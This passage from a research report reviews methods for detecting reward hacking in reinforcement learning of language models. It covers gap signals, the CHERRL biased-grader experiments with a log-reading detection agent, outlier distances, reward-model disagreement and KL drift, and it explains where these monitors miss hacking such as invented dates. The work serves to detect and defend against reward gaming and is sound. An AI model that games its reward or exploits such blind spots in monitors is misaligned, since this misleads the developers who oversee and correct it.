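In all four main runs, Δ closely tracked the scores from the panel of three stronger models, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It also peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score. The training reward gave no warning that the panel's score had peaked. With the weak verifier, it was still highest at or near the last checkpoint.

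The signal also worked for larger models on the medical questions. It peaked at the same checkpoint as the panel's score for the 7B and 14B models, and 75 steps earlier for the 32B model. Stopping at its peak would have lowered the panel's reward by at most 0.13% compared with the best checkpoint.

Longer answers don't seem to explain these results. Answers grew more with the weak verifier (4.1 times as long in medicine) than with the strong one (2.8 times), yet Δ stalled or reversed only with the weak verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues also checked that the answers written with the rubric, which serve as the standard for comparison, did not deteriorate during training.

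But the gap measures progress only on the rubric's criteria, so it can't show that the rubric rewards making too many claims. With the strong verifier, the gap kept improving until the end of the medical run, while judges without the rubric came to prefer the starting model. If a summarization rubric gave credit for the bridge's age, a model that learned to add the date would also appear to be improving.

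The panel may also make some of the same errors as the verifiers. A developer could try replacing the rubric with an instruction to use nothing outside the source, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

### An agent that reads training logs

It is hard to evaluate an alarm without knowing when reward hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding known biases to a grader. In their environment, called CHERRL, one language model judges an answer by a rubric, and another checks for a particular feature. The training reward is

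$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical advice. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

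They dated the start of hacking to the step when the average bonus had reached a set level and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, used the most frequent result as the reference step, and reported the full range.

Their detection agent then searched the training logs for the same moment. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not to the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers, looked for a suspicious pattern, and examined the steps in between more closely. A simpler monitor judged examples from 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time. The table shows the step at which each placed the start of hacking.

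| Rewarded feature | Reference step (range) | Agent | Simpler monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, HealthBench | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Specific words, HealthBench | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Specific words, VerInstruct | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

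The agent was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format run, where the change was gradual. General coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. The simpler monitor missed three runs, and giving it the scores didn't help. Its misses support using a baseline, because a style that looks harmless in a single answer becomes suspicious when it has spread since the start of training.

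These results don't show that the agent would work as an alarm for unsupported additions. None of the injected biases rewarded unsupported content, and a repeated closing phrase is much easier to notice than a plausible, unsupported date that differs from one summary to the next. To catch such a date, the agent would have to compare each claim with its source.

All six test runs contained reward hacking, so they also can't be used to measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also searched the logs of completed runs, in which the late answers made the pattern obvious. To work as an alarm, it would have to recognize the pattern early in a run.

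The agent's explanations could be wrong even when its timing was nearly right. On the HealthBench run that rewarded self-praise, a version of the agent using a different language model was off by one step but gave a format template as the cause, so a developer who trusted its explanation would fix the wrong problem.

CHERRL also suggests measuring early in training. The model tended to exploit a bias earlier if the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Extra detail may well be such a feature, so a reward for additions could take effect early. In one of the six runs, the model was already exploiting the bias by step 68, so a developer who first measured at step 100 would have missed the start. The start is also hard to predict from earlier runs. Deng and colleagues found that it varied substantially even between repeated runs of the same coding setup.

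### Signals that don't use the source

Other detectors look for unusual outputs or rewards instead of comparing claims with a document, so they can be used for almost any task but are less suited to finding additions that look normal.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each output into a short list of numbers. Its training keeps information that predicts human preferences and discards the rest. The researchers then measure how far an output lies from those of the model before reinforcement learning:

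$$D=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here s represents the output, μ is the earlier model's average, and Σ describes how that model's outputs normally vary. An output is an outlier if a distance this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The alarm is the share of outputs that are outliers.

In tests with four language models, this share stayed low at first and rose sharply when reward hacking appeared. GPT-4 had labeled the hacked outputs by looking for excessive caution, answers that missed the point, and verbose or repetitive text, but not for unsupported claims. A bridge summary with an invented date could read like any other summary and have a normal distance. If the earlier model already added such dates, its summaries would help define which distances are normal.

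In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to work out what training rewarded. They take one output from the trained model and several from the starting model, and train a network to identify the trained model's output. The features the network uses to identify it show what the training encouraged. The researchers split the network's score into contributions from separate features and look for features that contribute unusually strongly in known examples of reward hacking.

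In tests on an artificial reward, excessive length and excessive caution, the resulting score distinguished hacked from normal outputs with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the training reward. The network receives the prompt, which would include the source in a summarization task, but nothing requires it to compare the output with the source. It might learn that the trained model writes more dates without learning which dates are unsupported. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of hacking and works only after training, so it is better suited to an audit than to an alarm during training.

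A developer can also train several reward models and treat disagreement between their scores as a warning. Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with groups of reward models whose scores they combined in three ways, but they tested how well each method trained a model and didn't test how well disagreement detects hacking. Disagreement could reveal an addition that only one reward model scores highly. If all the reward models learned from raters who liked detail and didn't check it, their scores would probably agree even when the detail was unsupported.

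Drift from the starting model is the simplest signal, since many training runs already compute the KL divergence. But the survey by Wang and colleagues points out that a model can exploit a cheap feature, such as a flattering tone, with little effect on the overall divergence. Suppose a model raises the share of summaries with an invented construction date from 10% to 60% and changes nothing else. The KL divergence per summary would be

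$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9}\approx0.75$$

Harmless rewording could easily cause as much drift as unsupported additions, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which change occurred. Large drift may be a good reason to look at the outputs, but small drift doesn't rule out additions.

### Arguments for and against tripwires

The alarm can work even if the checker is imperfect. As long as the checker's error rates stay constant, they affect the baseline and later checkpoints equally, so a rise in the flagged share still indicates more additions. The developer doesn't need to know in advance why the grader rewards additions. Checking can be cheap with a small model such as MiniCheck, although splitting outputs into claims and paying human reviewers would add to the cost.

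However, the error rates may change during training. If the grader and the checker are similar language models, both may accept a well-known fact from memory even when the source doesn't state it, and training would then favor the additions that the alarm misses. Using a different type of checker reduces this risk. For example, two translation metrics disagreed about a translation with an added clause, although the disagreement doesn't show which metric is right. Regular human review of accepted claims is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the grader and the checker making different mistakes.

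Errors can also change in the other direction. A checker may wrongly flag a legitimate inference, such as George Harrison's age calculated from two dates in the source. If a model learns to combine facts more often, the checker will flag more supported claims. In the earlier example, if the checker wrongly flagged 16.3% of supported claims instead of 10%, the flagged share would reach 19% with no increase in additions. Reviewers could recognize this false alarm because only 18% of the flags would be correct, compared with 55% after a real increase in additions.

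The alarm may correctly flag unsupported additions that are true and acceptable. A developer can therefore use separate sets of prompts, one that forbids outside information and one that invites explanations. A rise in unsupported additions on the first set indicates a fault. On the second set, reviewers would also have to judge whether the additions are true and useful.

Many tasks have no source to check against. For open questions, a developer could check claims against the web, but the alarm would measure factuality rather than faithfulness. Another option is to include source-based test prompts in a run that trains mainly on open questions. A rise in unsupported additions on those prompts would show that a habit of adding detail had spread to summaries and document-based answers. Even if the alarm didn't go off, the model could still be inventing facts in its answers to open questions.
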